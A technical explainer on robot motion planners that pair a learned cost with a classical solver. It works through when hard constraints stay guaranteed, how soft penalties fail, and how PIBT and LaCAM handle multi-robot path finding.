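# Hard safety constraints from a classical solver with a learned cost: what is guaranteed and when it fails

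## Costs, constraints and solvers

Motion planning means working out in advance how a robot, vehicle or fleet should move. In one family of planners, a neural network supplies numbers that rank plans from better to worse. A conventional algorithm, written by engineers, then returns a well-ranked plan that meets a fixed list of safety conditions, for example that no two robots occupy the same place. Researchers have built such planners for simulated warehouse fleets and for mobile robots in narrow corridors. Because the network affects only the ranking, the claim is that a badly trained network should make motion slower and less comfortable but never cause a collision. This claim is correct under certain conditions, and stating them requires a few terms from control theory and robot routing.

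A planning problem consists of a model, constraints and a cost, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) sets out in general form. The model, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), predicts how the system moves. The state at the next time step (position, speed, heading) depends on the current state x, the control input u (steering, throttle) and a disturbance w (wind, wheel slip). The constraints, g(x, u) ≤ 0, define which states and inputs are allowed. The cost J scores each possible way of behaving, with lower scores being better. For a car approaching a parked van, the model is the physics of the car, one constraint is that the outlines of the car and van never overlap, and the cost weighs the discomfort of braking against the time lost.

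The feasible set contains every plan that, according to the model, the system can carry out without breaking a constraint. A solver is a hand-written search or optimization algorithm that returns a plan from this set or reports failure. It can fail because the set is empty or because it didn't find a plan that exists. A solver is complete if it finds a feasible plan whenever one exists, but many fast solvers are not complete.

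Constraints in this sense are hard, meaning that every accepted plan must satisfy them regardless of cost. A soft constraint only adds a penalty to the cost, so the solver can violate it when doing so lowers the total. Suppose touching an obstacle adds a penalty of 100, and the only way around it adds 120 for lost time. The lowest-cost plan then goes through the obstacle. *AC-SMPC* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot navigation in tight spaces, likewise notes that a finite collision penalty discourages a robot from coming close to objects but does not enforce the constraint.

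Raising the penalty does help. The penalty is usually applied through a slack variable ε, which loosens the constraint to g(x, u) ≤ ε while the cost grows with ε. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems (roughly, those without misleading local optima) a large enough linear penalty is exact, meaning that the softened problem gives the same answer as the hard one whenever the hard one has an answer. Violations then appear only when nothing could have satisfied every constraint. How large the penalty must be depends on the rest of the cost, so if a network sets the rest of the cost, a penalty that was once large enough may later be too small.

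### Two settings: robots on a graph, and control over a short horizon

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) means finding paths on a graph for many robots so that they never collide. In *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) gave the field a common set of definitions. The graph's vertices are places, usually grid cells, and its edges join neighbouring places. Each robot fills exactly one vertex. It can either wait or move to a neighbouring vertex, and each action takes exactly one time step.

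Robots A and B are at positions a(t) and b(t) at step t. A vertex collision occurs when both robots are in the same cell, so that a(t) = b(t). A swap occurs when the robots trade places, so that a(t+1) = b(t) and b(t+1) = a(t). They would then meet head-on along the edge between their cells. Stern and colleagues call a swap a swapping conflict, while others, including Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, call it an edge conflict. A solution is valid if it contains neither kind of collision. Most search-based algorithms let a robot enter a cell in the same step that another robot leaves it, so someone still has to choose what counts as a collision.

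In the one-shot version, each robot has one start and one goal, and the cost is usually either the makespan (the number of steps until the last robot arrives) or the sum of all the robots' travel times. Two robots that need 4 and 7 steps give a makespan of 7 and a sum of 11. In the lifelong version, which applies to warehouses, a robot that reaches its goal immediately gets another, and the objective is throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches in a given time. Practical algorithms split the lifelong problem into a series of one-shot problems. For example, the planner of Zheng and colleagues plans a fixed number of steps ahead, lets the robots carry out some or all of them, and plans again.

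Finding the best solution to even a one-shot instance is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case as fleets grow. This is why people accept incomplete solvers. A popular shortcut is to route the robots one at a time, each around the paths of those already routed, but depending on the order, this can miss a solution that exists. Suppose four cells lie in a row, with a single side bay next to the second cell. Robot A has to get from cell 1 to cell 4, and robot B from cell 4 to cell 1. If the solver routes A first, A goes straight to cell 4, B cannot reach the bay in time, and the solver reports failure. If it routes B first, A moves into the bay to let B pass, and both arrive.

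The other setting, model predictive control (MPC), suits machines that move continuously and have momentum. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describe the cycle. At every time step the controller takes the current state s and looks for the best sequence of N actions, u(0) to u(N−1). In simplified form it solves:

minimize V(x(N)) + Σ l(x(k), u(k)), summing over k = 0 to N−1,
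subject to x(0) = s, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) and g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0.

Here l is the cost of a single step, N is the horizon, and V is a rough estimate of the cost after the horizon ends. The controller applies only the first action, u(0), then solves the problem again from the new state. With 20 steps of a tenth of a second each, it plans two seconds ahead and revises its plan ten times a second. Most versions leave the disturbance w out of the planning model and rely on the repeated solving to correct for it.

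*From Shadow to Light* (Vahidi-Moghaddam, Haeri Boroujeni et al., 2025) compares a controller that reacts only to its current measurement to a driver in thick fog who sees only the car directly ahead. It compares MPC to the same driver on a clear day, who can see a curve coming and slow down for it. The analogy is fair as long as one remembers that MPC predicts only as far as its horizon.

### Why people learn the cost

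The collision rules above can be written as two short equations, and they don't change with the time of day or the passenger's preferences. It is much harder to specify which collision-free plans are good.

In driving, for example, people can recognize considerate behavior, and most can manage it, but few could say how much weight to give a late merge relative to a hard brake. Zeng, Luo and colleagues write in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* that hand-built cost functions work poorly in real traffic and take tremendous engineering effort to tune. They instead trained a network on recordings of human drivers, with a training signal that pushes the lowest-cost trajectory towards the one the human took, so nobody has to explain the human's choices. Wu and colleagues report a related problem with small robots among moving obstacles. Because gaps open and close, a controller with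 a fixed cost for straying from its reference path may just wait, or may move at the wrong moment.

Warehouse congestion is hard for a different reason. Everyone agrees that the goal is throughput and can measure it, but throughput depends on a long stretch of operation, while the solver chooses only the next few moves. *Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual approach myopic, since each one-shot problem contains only the robots' current goals, and solving every one optimally may not give the best throughput. The solver needs a substitute cost that it can minimize now and that keeps traffic flowing later. The paper builds this substitute by assigning costs to the edges of the graph. Giving an aisle a lower cost in one direction than in the other reduces head-on meetings, and giving crowded areas high costs sends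 robots around them.

People have tried to set such costs by hand. The standard scheme, crisscross, alternates the preferred direction from one row or column to the next. It speeds up the algorithms but does not always raise throughput. Priorities are no easier to choose. Twenty robots can be routed in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a short-sighted choice can cause a jam several planning rounds later. Cathy Wu, the senior author of that work, says in MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* that pure machine learning still struggles with complex optimization problems, that human experts need a lot of time to design good methods, and that using the experts' methods in the right place makes the learning problem much simpler.

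The driving network is therefore trained on examples of what people prefer, while the warehouse network learns from simulation which short-term costs serve a long-term goal that people have already stated.

In 2019 Zeng and colleagues used a network to assign a cost to every location around a car at each moment of the next few seconds, then picked the lowest-cost trajectory from a sample that the car could physically drive. For warehouse traffic, Zhang and colleagues optimized edge weights offline. *Online Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) generated the weights during operation from traffic patterns, and *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs* (2026) optimized edge directions as well. By 2025 hybrids of learning and classical search were common enough that Wang, Xu and colleagues gave them their own category in *Where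 Paths Collide*, a survey of MAPF. In 2026 Zheng and colleagues published their learned priorities. In control, the network in *CA-AC-MPC* (2026) outputs the coefficients of the MPC cost at each time step, replacing a cost function that engineers specify for each task. Wu and colleagues combined a learned cost of this type with explicit collision constraints.

### Where learning can enter

Reiter and colleagues write the general problem as minimizing L_φ(z) subject to g_φ(z; s) ≥ 0, where z is the plan, s is the current state, and φ is the set of parameters that training can adjust, often the output of a network. Their g uses the opposite sign convention from the one above and includes the model. In this general form, φ appears in both the cost L and the constraints g, so attaching a network to a solver does not by itself keep the network out of the constraints.

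A designer can keep the learned output φ out of the constraints by letting it enter only L. For the safety claim, this is what makes it a learned cost: it changes how the solver ranks plans but not which plans the solver may return. Examples include the weights that Wu and colleagues' network assigns to tracking errors and the edge weights of Zhang and colleagues, who note that these alter the objective "without compromising feasibility". A priority order is not a cost in the everyday sense, but it can be treated as one here because it steers the solver towards one collision-free set of paths over another without changing the definition of a collision. An infinite edge weight, however, acts as a constraint because it closes the edge. Zhang and colleagues keep their weights between fixed positive bounds, which rules this out.

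A network can also learn the model or the constraints. It might predict how a robot slides on a wet floor, or where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and the solver would then avoid the pedestrian's predicted position. Schoellig and colleagues list several methods that learn a model together with a bound on its error, which lets them give robust or probabilistic guarantees. These guarantees depend on the error bound, so they no longer hold regardless of what the network outputs. Reiter and colleagues say that training every part of the controller purely for performance loses safety, among other things, particularly if the model or the constraints may change.

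Finally, the network can produce the action itself, with no solver to enforce the constraints. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods lists "none intrinsic" as the guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward without a model of its surroundings. A network that corrects the solver's answer afterwards belongs in the same group. Reiter and colleagues warn that such corrections can make a safe action unsafe, because nothing checks the corrected action. In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026) conclude that clever training may lower the risk of harm dramatically, but that comprehensive guarantees have to come from outside statistical learning. They use MPC as the lower layer of a care robot for that purpose. Their argument leaves open how accurate the hand-written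 model is.

The safety claim applies only to planners that learn nothing but the cost, and it covers only the constraints that the solver treats as hard, which may not include collision avoidance. In the 2019 driving planner by Zeng and colleagues, the limits on steering and acceleration are hard, but other vehicles affect the choice of trajectory only through the learned cost, which they clip to between −1000 and +1000. Collision avoidance is therefore a soft constraint with a bounded penalty. Wu and colleagues formulate collision avoidance as a hard constraint, but the problem their robot solves at each step adds bounded slack to the collision constraints and keeps only the actuator limits strictly hard.

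## Why the constraints hold whatever the learned cost says

Let F be the feasible set, let c_θ(x) be the cost that a network with parameters θ gives to a plan x, and let x* be the plan that the solver returns. If

x* ∈ argmin c_θ(x) over x ∈ F,

then x* ∈ F for every θ. The proof takes one line. Whatever minimizes a cost over F is a member of F, and θ does not appear in the definition of F. Retraining the network, corrupting its weights or replacing its output with random numbers can change which member of F the solver returns, but it cannot produce a plan outside F.

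The argument holds for any plan from F, optimal or not, so it also covers fast approximate solvers that return a mediocre set of paths. The same reasoning applies to hand-written costs, so the constraints still hold if an engineer types the cost in wrongly.

Control theorists made this argument well before the current planners existed. In *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) proposed a controller with two models of the same machine. The constraints use a fixed linear model with a known bound on its error, and the cost uses a model that statistical methods keep updating. They point out that the controller's stability and robustness do not depend on which terms the cost contains, and describe this as decoupling safety from performance.

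They do require the cost to be non-negative and have a bounded rate of change, but these conditions are mild. Some such condition is always necessary because a bad enough input can break the solver. For example, many shortest-path algorithms can give wrong answers if an edge weight is negative. "For every θ" therefore means every θ that gives the solver a cost it can process. Designers can enforce such conditions outside the network. Wu and colleagues pass their network's output through a fixed function that keeps the weights within set bounds and the cost bowl-shaped, so each optimization problem stays convex.

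### Five premises

It takes five premises to get from "x* is in F" to "the robot does not hit anything":

1. The network changes only the cost.
2. The solver returns a member of F or reports failure.
3. F is not empty, now or at any later step.
4. Any plan in F is safe in the world.
5. The machine carries out the plan as computed.

The first two are enough to prove that every returned plan satisfies the written constraints. Anyone with the equations and the code can check the first by tracing where the network's output goes. The second can be proved for an algorithm, but real software has rounding errors, tolerances and time limits, so for a running planner it is partly an engineering claim. The third is a mathematical result if someone has proved it for a stated model, and such proofs assume a limit on how wrong the model can be. The last two are entirely engineering claims, because no theorem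 about F can show that a pedestrian is where the sensors place her or that the brakes will respond on time.

The third premise needs care because F depends on the current state, which depends on earlier actions that the learned cost helped to select. Even a network with no access to the constraints can therefore lead a car, through a series of permitted actions, to a position from which no permitted plan exists.

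Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2021) prove in *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function* that this cannot happen with one kind of MPC. One of their motivating cases is heating and air conditioning, where the unknown part of the cost is how each occupant trades comfort against energy. Their theorem states that if a plan is feasible now under any parameters θ, then after the controller applies the first action, the new state satisfies the constraints and a feasible plan exists at the next step under any parameters θ′. θ and θ′ need not be related, so the learning algorithm can change the cost completely between steps.

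A cart on a rail shows how the proof works. The cart's position must stay between −10 and 10. At each step the motor can move it by up to 2 units in either direction, and a disturbance can then push it by up to 0.5. The controller accepts an action only if the predicted next position is between −9.5 and 9.5, so the disturbance can't push the cart past −10 or 10. From either limit, the motor can move the cart back by the 0.5 needed to satisfy the rule again, so a permitted action always exists. If the learned cost rewards being as far to the right as possible, the cart will stay around 9.5 and never pass 10, though that behavior may be useless.

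The range from −10 to 10 is a control-invariant set for this cart, which means that from any state in the range, some admissible action always keeps the cart inside it. If the motor could move the cart by only 0.3 per step, the disturbance could always move it farther, no such set would exist, and the theorem would not apply. Dogan and colleagues assume that the controller is given an invariant set, the linear part of the dynamics, and a bound on the rest. These assumptions are about the machine, not the quality of the learning.

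### What changes when a penalty replaces the constraint

Suppose a robot should stop as close as possible to position 10, but must not go past 8. The planner minimizes a(x − 10)² subject to x ≤ 8, where a > 0 is a weight that a network supplies. The cost falls as x rises towards 10, so the best permitted answer is 8 for every a.

Now remove the constraint and add the quadratic penalty ρ·max(0, x − 8)² to the cost. Beyond 8, the total is lowest where a(x − 10) + ρ(x − 8) = 0, which gives

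x = (10a + 8ρ)/(a + ρ).

The robot overshoots the limit by 2a/(a + ρ), which is positive for every finite ρ. With ρ = 9, a weight of a = 1 gives x = 8.2, and a = 9 gives x = 9. An engineer who tested the planner at a = 1 and accepted an overshoot of 0.2 would see it grow to 1 if the next round of training raised a to 9.

With a linear penalty, ρ·max(0, x − 8), the robot instead stops exactly at 8 as long as ρ ≥ 4a. Just past the limit, moving farther lowers the original cost at a rate of 4a and raises the penalty at a rate of ρ. If ρ is smaller than 4a, the robot stops at x = 10 − ρ/(2a), which is 10 when there is no penalty. With ρ = 9, the robot stays within the limit as long as a ≤ 2.25.

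| Learned weight a | Hard constraint | Quadratic penalty, ρ = 9 | Linear penalty, ρ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.20 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.36 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.62 | 8.88 |
| 9 | 8 | 9.00 | 9.50 |

The linear penalty works perfectly at a = 1 and a = 2 but does worse than the quadratic penalty by a = 4, so tests at the two smaller values would not reveal the problem.

The quantity 4a is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as the limit moves outward. The same threshold exists in general. For the convex quadratic problems common in MPC, *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC* (Wu and Braatz, 2024) states that the linear penalty is exact if ρ exceeds the largest multiplier. A quadratic penalty would need an infinite ρ to be exact. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke,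 1991) traces the idea to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967.

*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) allows ρ to equal the multiplier rather than requiring it to be larger. When they are equal, its lemma guarantees only that the hard-constrained solution is one of the penalized problem's solutions, and others may violate the constraint. For example, if the cost is −4x, x is limited to at most 8, and ρ = 4, every x from 8 upwards has a penalized cost of −32, so a solver could return 800.

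In practice, designers rarely know the multiplier. It changes with the state, so *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) requires ρ to exceed the largest multiplier over all feasible starting states. The paper adds that this bound is generally unknown in advance, so designers tune ρ instead. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) writes the bound as a nonconvex maximization problem, which is hard to solve. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) gives a way to compute a bound by solving a series of linear programs, but Wu and Braatz consider this method complicated.

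These methods take the cost as given. If a network sets the cost, the maximum has to cover every cost the network could output as well as every state. In the example, ρ = 20 is sufficient if the learned weight is capped at 5, but no finite ρ is sufficient without a cap. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* points out a problem with choosing an enormous ρ to be safe, which is that at some size the penalty becomes so much larger than the original cost that the optimizer can no longer numerically distinguish good plans from bad ones.

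Wu and Braatz designed their solver to finish in a number of steps that depends only on the size of the problem, so an unusual learned cost could not slow it down. It also always returns an answer, because it turns every constraint into a penalty. The actuator limits, which they call hard, get larger penalties. By the definitions used here, all of these constraints are soft, and a learned cost with large enough weights could override any of them.

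The corridor robot of Wu and colleagues, with its capped slack, is an intermediate case. Because the penalty on slack is quadratic, the solver will generally use a little slack whenever a constraint prevents a lower cost, even if a plan without slack exists. The amount depends on weights that the network sets, but the cap holds whatever those weights are. If x ≤ 8 + s and s can be at most 0.5, then x never exceeds 8.5 for any a, so the guarantee applies to the looser limit. If the cap is smaller than the safety margin already built into the constraint, the looser limit still rules out contact, at least in the planner's simplified geometry.

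In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a simulated robot with explicit constraints and capped slack had no collisions or boundary crossings in 20 trials. When a collision penalty replaced the constraints, the robot collided or crossed a boundary in all 20. A larger penalty might have done better, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about penalties in general, but its direction is consistent with the algebra.

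### What counts as changing only the cost

The first premise is stricter than necessary. Suppose a learned output changes the feasible set from F to F_θ. If F_θ is a subset of F for every θ, any plan the solver returns is also in F, so the network can rule out safe plans without weakening the safety claim. However, F_θ may be empty when F is not, which would leave the solver with no plan to return.

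*Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs* optimizes edge directions. Making an aisle one-way only removes moves, so it cannot cause a collision, but it can cut off a robot's only route to its goal.

An infinite cost closes an edge only if the solver discards infinitely expensive routes. *Online Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* plans with priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), a solver that uses path costs only to rank each robot's possible next moves. PIBT would rank an infinitely expensive move last but could still choose it.

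Learned safety margins are more dangerous than learned costs. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveys planners that use them. In one, a network uses laser measurements and the planned path to predict how much clearance to keep, which sets the planner's minimum distance to obstacles. In another, a trained policy adjusts the safety distance and the maximum speed along with the cost weights. A larger margin shrinks the feasible set, and a smaller one allows plans that the original margin excluded. Shen and colleagues warn that poorly chosen parameters can make such a planner unsafe or overly cautious.

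Engineers can repair this by setting a fixed minimum distance d_min and having the planner use the larger of d_min and the learned distance. The network can then only increase the required distance above d_min, so the guarantee holds for d_min.

*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) distinguishes two ways a learning system can tune MPC. The learner may adjust the cost weights, or it may relax or tighten the sets of allowed states and inputs. Of these changes to the sets, only tightening passes the subset test. The horizon length belongs with the constraints, although the paper groups it with the cost weights. The planner checks constraints only at steps within the horizon, so cutting it from 20 steps to 5 removes the checks on the other 15.

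A planner can use predictions of how people and vehicles will move in its cost or in its constraints, and Shen and colleagues describe an example of each. Heuer and colleagues add a penalty to the MPC cost for coming close to the predicted positions of people. Only the cost changes, so the first premise holds, but the guarantee doesn't cover avoiding people because that is not a hard constraint. Lindemann and colleagues put the predictions into the constraints. They measure a predictor's errors on recorded data, use them to draw a region around each predicted position that should contain the person with a chosen probability, and forbid the robot to enter that region. This technique, conformal prediction, gives a probabilistic guarantee. A 95% region can miss the person one time in twenty, and that figure depends on future crowds behaving like the recorded ones.

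A learned model of the robot's own motion would normally break the first premise too, because the model helps to define F. The controller of Aswani and colleagues avoids this by using the learned model only in the cost. They kept it out of the constraints on purpose, since a learned model that fits the machine badly can make a controller perform arbitrarily badly. Whether the premise holds depends on where a network's output enters the problem, so the same network can satisfy it in one planner and break it in another.

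The hardest case to classify is a learned warm start, where a network supplies an iterative solver's initial guess, because the guess is neither a cost nor a constraint. Often it affects only speed. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (2025), the solver reached the same trajectory with and without the learned guess, but took fewer iterations with it.

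On nonconvex problems, the guess can also determine whether the solver succeeds. *Learning-Accelerated Optimization-based Trajectory Planning for Cooperative Aerial-Ground Handover Missions* (2026) reports that, over 100 randomized runs, learned guesses cut the average computation time from 4.38 to 1.44 seconds and raised the number of successful runs from 96 to 100. A bad guess can presumably make some runs fail.

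A failed run doesn't undermine the safety claim if the solver reports the failure, but some solvers don't. *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* (2021) covers a popular family of methods that solve a nonconvex problem through a sequence of convex approximations. Two of them, SCvx and GuSTO, always converge to a trajectory, but it isn't guaranteed to satisfy the original constraints. The paper cautions that it often does in practice, but that this hasn't been proved and there are limits to how bad the initial guess can be. A planner that executes whatever such a method returns therefore violates the second premise, and a learned initial guess affects how often the returned trajectory breaks the constraints.

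The remedy is to test the final trajectory against the original constraints and treat any violation as a failure. *DiffuSolve* (2024) uses such a test to compare several methods of generating initial guesses, with 600 samples from each. None of the raw samples was both feasible and locally optimal. Some passed after the solver refined them, and the share that passed depended on the method that generated them.

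### Constraint satisfaction, completeness and performance

People often conflate three claims when they call a planner of this kind reliable. Constraint satisfaction means that every plan the solver returns is in F. Completeness means that the solver finds a plan whenever one exists. Good performance means that the plan is fast, cheap or comfortable, and arrives in time to be useful. The one-line proof establishes only constraint satisfaction, which holds even for a solver that always reports failure.

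*Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with networks that give each robot on a grid a probability for each of five actions: moving in one of four directions or waiting. PIBT then tries the actions in an order based on those probabilities and returns a joint move without collisions. It can always do so because every robot waiting in place is a valid move, so no network output can cause a collision on the grid. However, this combination is not complete, because the robots may block each other forever.

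To make the method complete, Veerapaneni and colleagues placed the network and PIBT inside LaCAM, a search that can back out of a dead end and try other joint positions. Given enough time and memory, LaCAM examines every joint position the robots can reach. The network changes only the order in which LaCAM examines them, so the combination is as complete as LaCAM alone.

They tested both designs with MAGAT, an existing trained network, on a 32-by-32 grid with random obstacles. An older scheme, which freezes any robot whose chosen move would cause a collision, solved 42% of the instances with 100 robots and none with 200. The same network solved 97% and 59%, respectively, with PIBT, and 100% and 87% with LaCAM. All three schemes block collisions, so they differed only in how often the robots reached their goals.

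With 300 robots, MAGAT inside LaCAM solved no instances within the limits of the test, even though the combination is complete. LaCAM solved all of the same instances when it ranked moves by shortest-path distance, and it also solved every instance with 400 robots. Completeness guarantees an answer eventually, but a poor learned ordering can delay that answer past any useful deadline.

The network did help when it had less influence. Veerapaneni and colleagues ranked moves by shortest-path distance and used MAGAT only to break ties, with PIBT choosing one step at a time. The total path cost on solved instances was about 10% lower than LaCAM's.

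## Multi-robot path finding with learned preferences

The safety argument is strongest for robots on a grid because they can always all wait, even when the network has steered them into a bad jam. A car at speed doesn't have this option, since it can't stop within one step. The network can still keep the robots from making progress, and most of the research on these planners is about preventing that.

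### How PIBT picks a joint move

A hundred robots with five actions each have about 8 × 10^69 possible joint moves at every step. PIBT never enumerates them. It plans a single step, one robot at a time, using a priority for each robot and a preference list that ranks the robot's own cell and the cells next to it. The original version ranks cells by shortest-path distance to the robot's goal and breaks ties at random. It works as follows:

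1. The highest-priority robot without a move goes down its list, skipping any cell that another robot has reserved for the next step and any move that would swap two robots.
2. It reserves the first cell left. If the cell is empty, or its occupant is already due to leave, the move stands.
3. If the cell holds a robot that has no move yet, PIBT plans that robot next, whatever its own priority. The pushed robot has to leave the cell, and may push another robot in the same way. This is priority inheritance.
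4. If the pushed robot has nowhere to go, it stays, and the robot that pushed it tries the next cell on its own list. This is backtracking.

Priority inheritance comes from real-time computing, where a low-priority task can hold up a high-priority one. *winPIBT* (2019) describes the same problem among robots, where a low-priority robot blocks a high-priority one.

PIBT always finishes with a valid joint move, because a reservation on an occupied cell becomes final only when the occupant has another cell to move to. *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023) gives pseudocode in which a robot whose attempts all fail is assigned its current cell, and the robot behind it must try another cell. In the worst case, every robot waits. This guarantee holds however the preference lists are produced, including when they are learned.

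The guarantee depends on robots leaving their cells on schedule. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) considers robots that may have to rotate on the spot before they can drive into the next cell. A pushed robot may then still be in its old cell at the next step, even though it has a cell to go to. Plain PIBT therefore no longer works, and the paper proposes a modified version.

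A valid joint move can still be very poor. *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) points out that the highest-priority robot in PIBT takes its most preferred cell even if that delays all the others, so PIBT can return arbitrarily bad solutions.

### A corridor where PIBT stalls

Four cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4, with a bay beside cell 2. Robot A starts in cell 2 and must reach cell 4. Robot B starts in cell 3 and must reach cell 1. A always has priority, and each robot ranks cells by distance to its own goal.

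At the first step, A requests cell 3, so B has to make way. B can't move to cell 2 because that would be a swap, so it backs into cell 4 and A takes cell 3. At the second step, A requests cell 4, but B's only exit is cell 3, which would again be a swap. A's next choice is to wait in cell 3, so both robots wait. Their positions haven't changed, so PIBT gives the same answer at every later step. The robots never collide, but they are deadlocked and never arrive.

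The standard version of PIBT changes robots' priorities over time, but that doesn't help in the corridor. As *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) describes, a robot's priority rises at each step until the robot reaches its goal, and then drops. Neither robot in the corridor reaches its goal, so both priorities rise together and A stays ahead. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) describes the same problem, in which the priority order never changes and PIBT can't clear a dead end.

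Another rule gives priority to the robot farther from its goal, with ties going to A. After the first step, A is one cell from its goal and B is three cells from its own, so B has priority and pushes A back to cell 2. Each is then two cells from its goal, so A has priority and B backs into cell 4 again. The robots shuttle between these two positions forever, which is a livelock.

Giving B permanent priority works half the time. B requests cell 2, and A has to choose between cell 1 and the bay, which are equally far from its goal. If A enters the bay, B drives past and both robots arrive after four steps. If A enters cell 1, it blocks B's goal and can't get out. PIBT plans only one step ahead, so it can't distinguish these choices.

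According to *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024), PIBT guarantees progress on maps where every cell lies on a cycle, so that robots can circulate instead of meeting head-on. Each robot then has the highest priority at some point and reaches its goal. The guarantee doesn't cover the corridor, which has no cycle. It also suits lifelong problems better than one-shot ones, because it ensures that each robot reaches its goal at some point, but not that all robots are on their goals at once.

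### Using a network's probabilities as the preference list

Many trained networks for MAPF see only the area around one robot, so robots that act on their outputs independently will sometimes choose conflicting moves. A component called a collision shield has to resolve these conflicts before the robots move.

The older kind of shield, the freezing scheme, had two weaknesses. A frozen robot could block the robot behind it, which then had to freeze too, so one conflict could stop a whole queue. The shield also used only each robot's chosen action, so if two robots chose the same empty cell, both stopped and might well choose it again at the next step.

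CS-PIBT, the combination of network and PIBT that Veerapaneni and colleagues tested, uses the probabilities of all five actions instead. When two robots propose the same cell, the one with higher priority gets it and the other tries its second choice. In the corridor, a network that has learned to put the bay at the top of A's list solves the problem in four steps, even with A in front. A network that has learned to prefer waiting leaves both robots in place forever, and one that outputs random numbers makes them wander, but none of these networks can make the robots collide.

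In the MAGAT tests described earlier, when freezing was used with few robots, most failures involved robots parked at their goals and blocking others. PIBT can push these parked robots aside.

Veerapaneni and colleagues also trained a deliberately weak network, with one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and no communication between robots. With freezing as the shield, it could handle only about 10 robots. With CS-PIBT it solved 88% of instances with 100 robots and 59% with 200, as many as MAGAT did. Inside LaCAM it solved 99% with 200 robots and 57% with 400. It had trained on the test map, so the comparison with MAGAT is not entirely fair. Still, replacing the freezing shield improved results more than keeping it and using a better network.

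Performance also depends on how the probabilities are turned into a list. One method sorts the actions from most to least probable. Another draws their order at random, weighted by the probabilities, so an action with probability 0.55 comes before one with 0.45 only 55% of the time. Random drawing worked clearly better. With strict sorting, pairs of robots often moved back and forth between the same few cells, while random drawing eventually broke the pattern. The collision guarantee is the same for both methods because PIBT still receives a complete list of the five actions.

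### Why search stays complete

*LaCAM* (2022) introduced an algorithm of the same name that searches over joint positions, each of which lists the cell of every robot. A solution is a sequence of joint positions from start to goal. Each joint position has far too many successors to list, so LaCAM uses PIBT to generate just one. If that joint position is new, the search continues from there.

If PIBT's moves lead to a joint position that LaCAM has already reached, LaCAM adds a constraint, for example that robot A must be in cell 2 at the next step, and PIBT fills in the other robots' moves. LaCAM constrains one robot at first, then two, and so on until the constraints fix every robot's next cell. By then it has tried every possible joint move from that position. If it searches every joint position it can reach without finding the goal, it reports that no solution exists.

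The corridor has five cells, counting the bay, so two robots have only 20 joint positions. Write (3, 4) for A in cell 3 and B in cell 4. From the start, (2, 3), PIBT proposes (3, 4), just as it did on its own. From (3, 4), PIBT proposes waiting, but LaCAM has already visited that position, so it begins adding constraints. The only new position LaCAM can reach is (2, 4), where A backs up and B stays. From there, LaCAM will eventually require A to enter the bay. B then moves up to cell 3, LaCAM requires A to stay in the bay, and B passes.

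| Step | PIBT alone, A first | One solution from LaCAM | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (bay, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (bay, 3) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (3, 4) | (bay, 2) | (4, 1) |
| 5 | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | |
| 6 | (3, 4) | (3, 1) | |
| 7 | (3, 4) | (4, 1) | |

LaCAM's solution includes an unnecessary detour to the right because the search keeps the first route it finds. An extension called LaCAM* continues searching after it reaches the goal and replaces parts of the route when it finds shortcuts. Given enough time, it would find the four-step solution. *Engineering LaCAM* (2023) describes a fast version of LaCAM* called lacam3.

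The constraints also keep LaCAM complete when it uses a network's preferences, because they eventually force the search to generate every successor, however low the network ranks it. Dropping all actions with a probability below, say, 1% to save time would break completeness, because a dropped action might be the only way into the bay.

### How much depends on accurate distances

Veerapaneni and colleagues acknowledged that LaCAM with ordinary distances was a better solver than any learned method they knew of. It found solutions faster, needed no training and worked on any two-dimensional map. However, it used exact shortest-path distances for every cell, which are easy to compute on a small known map but not in every setting.

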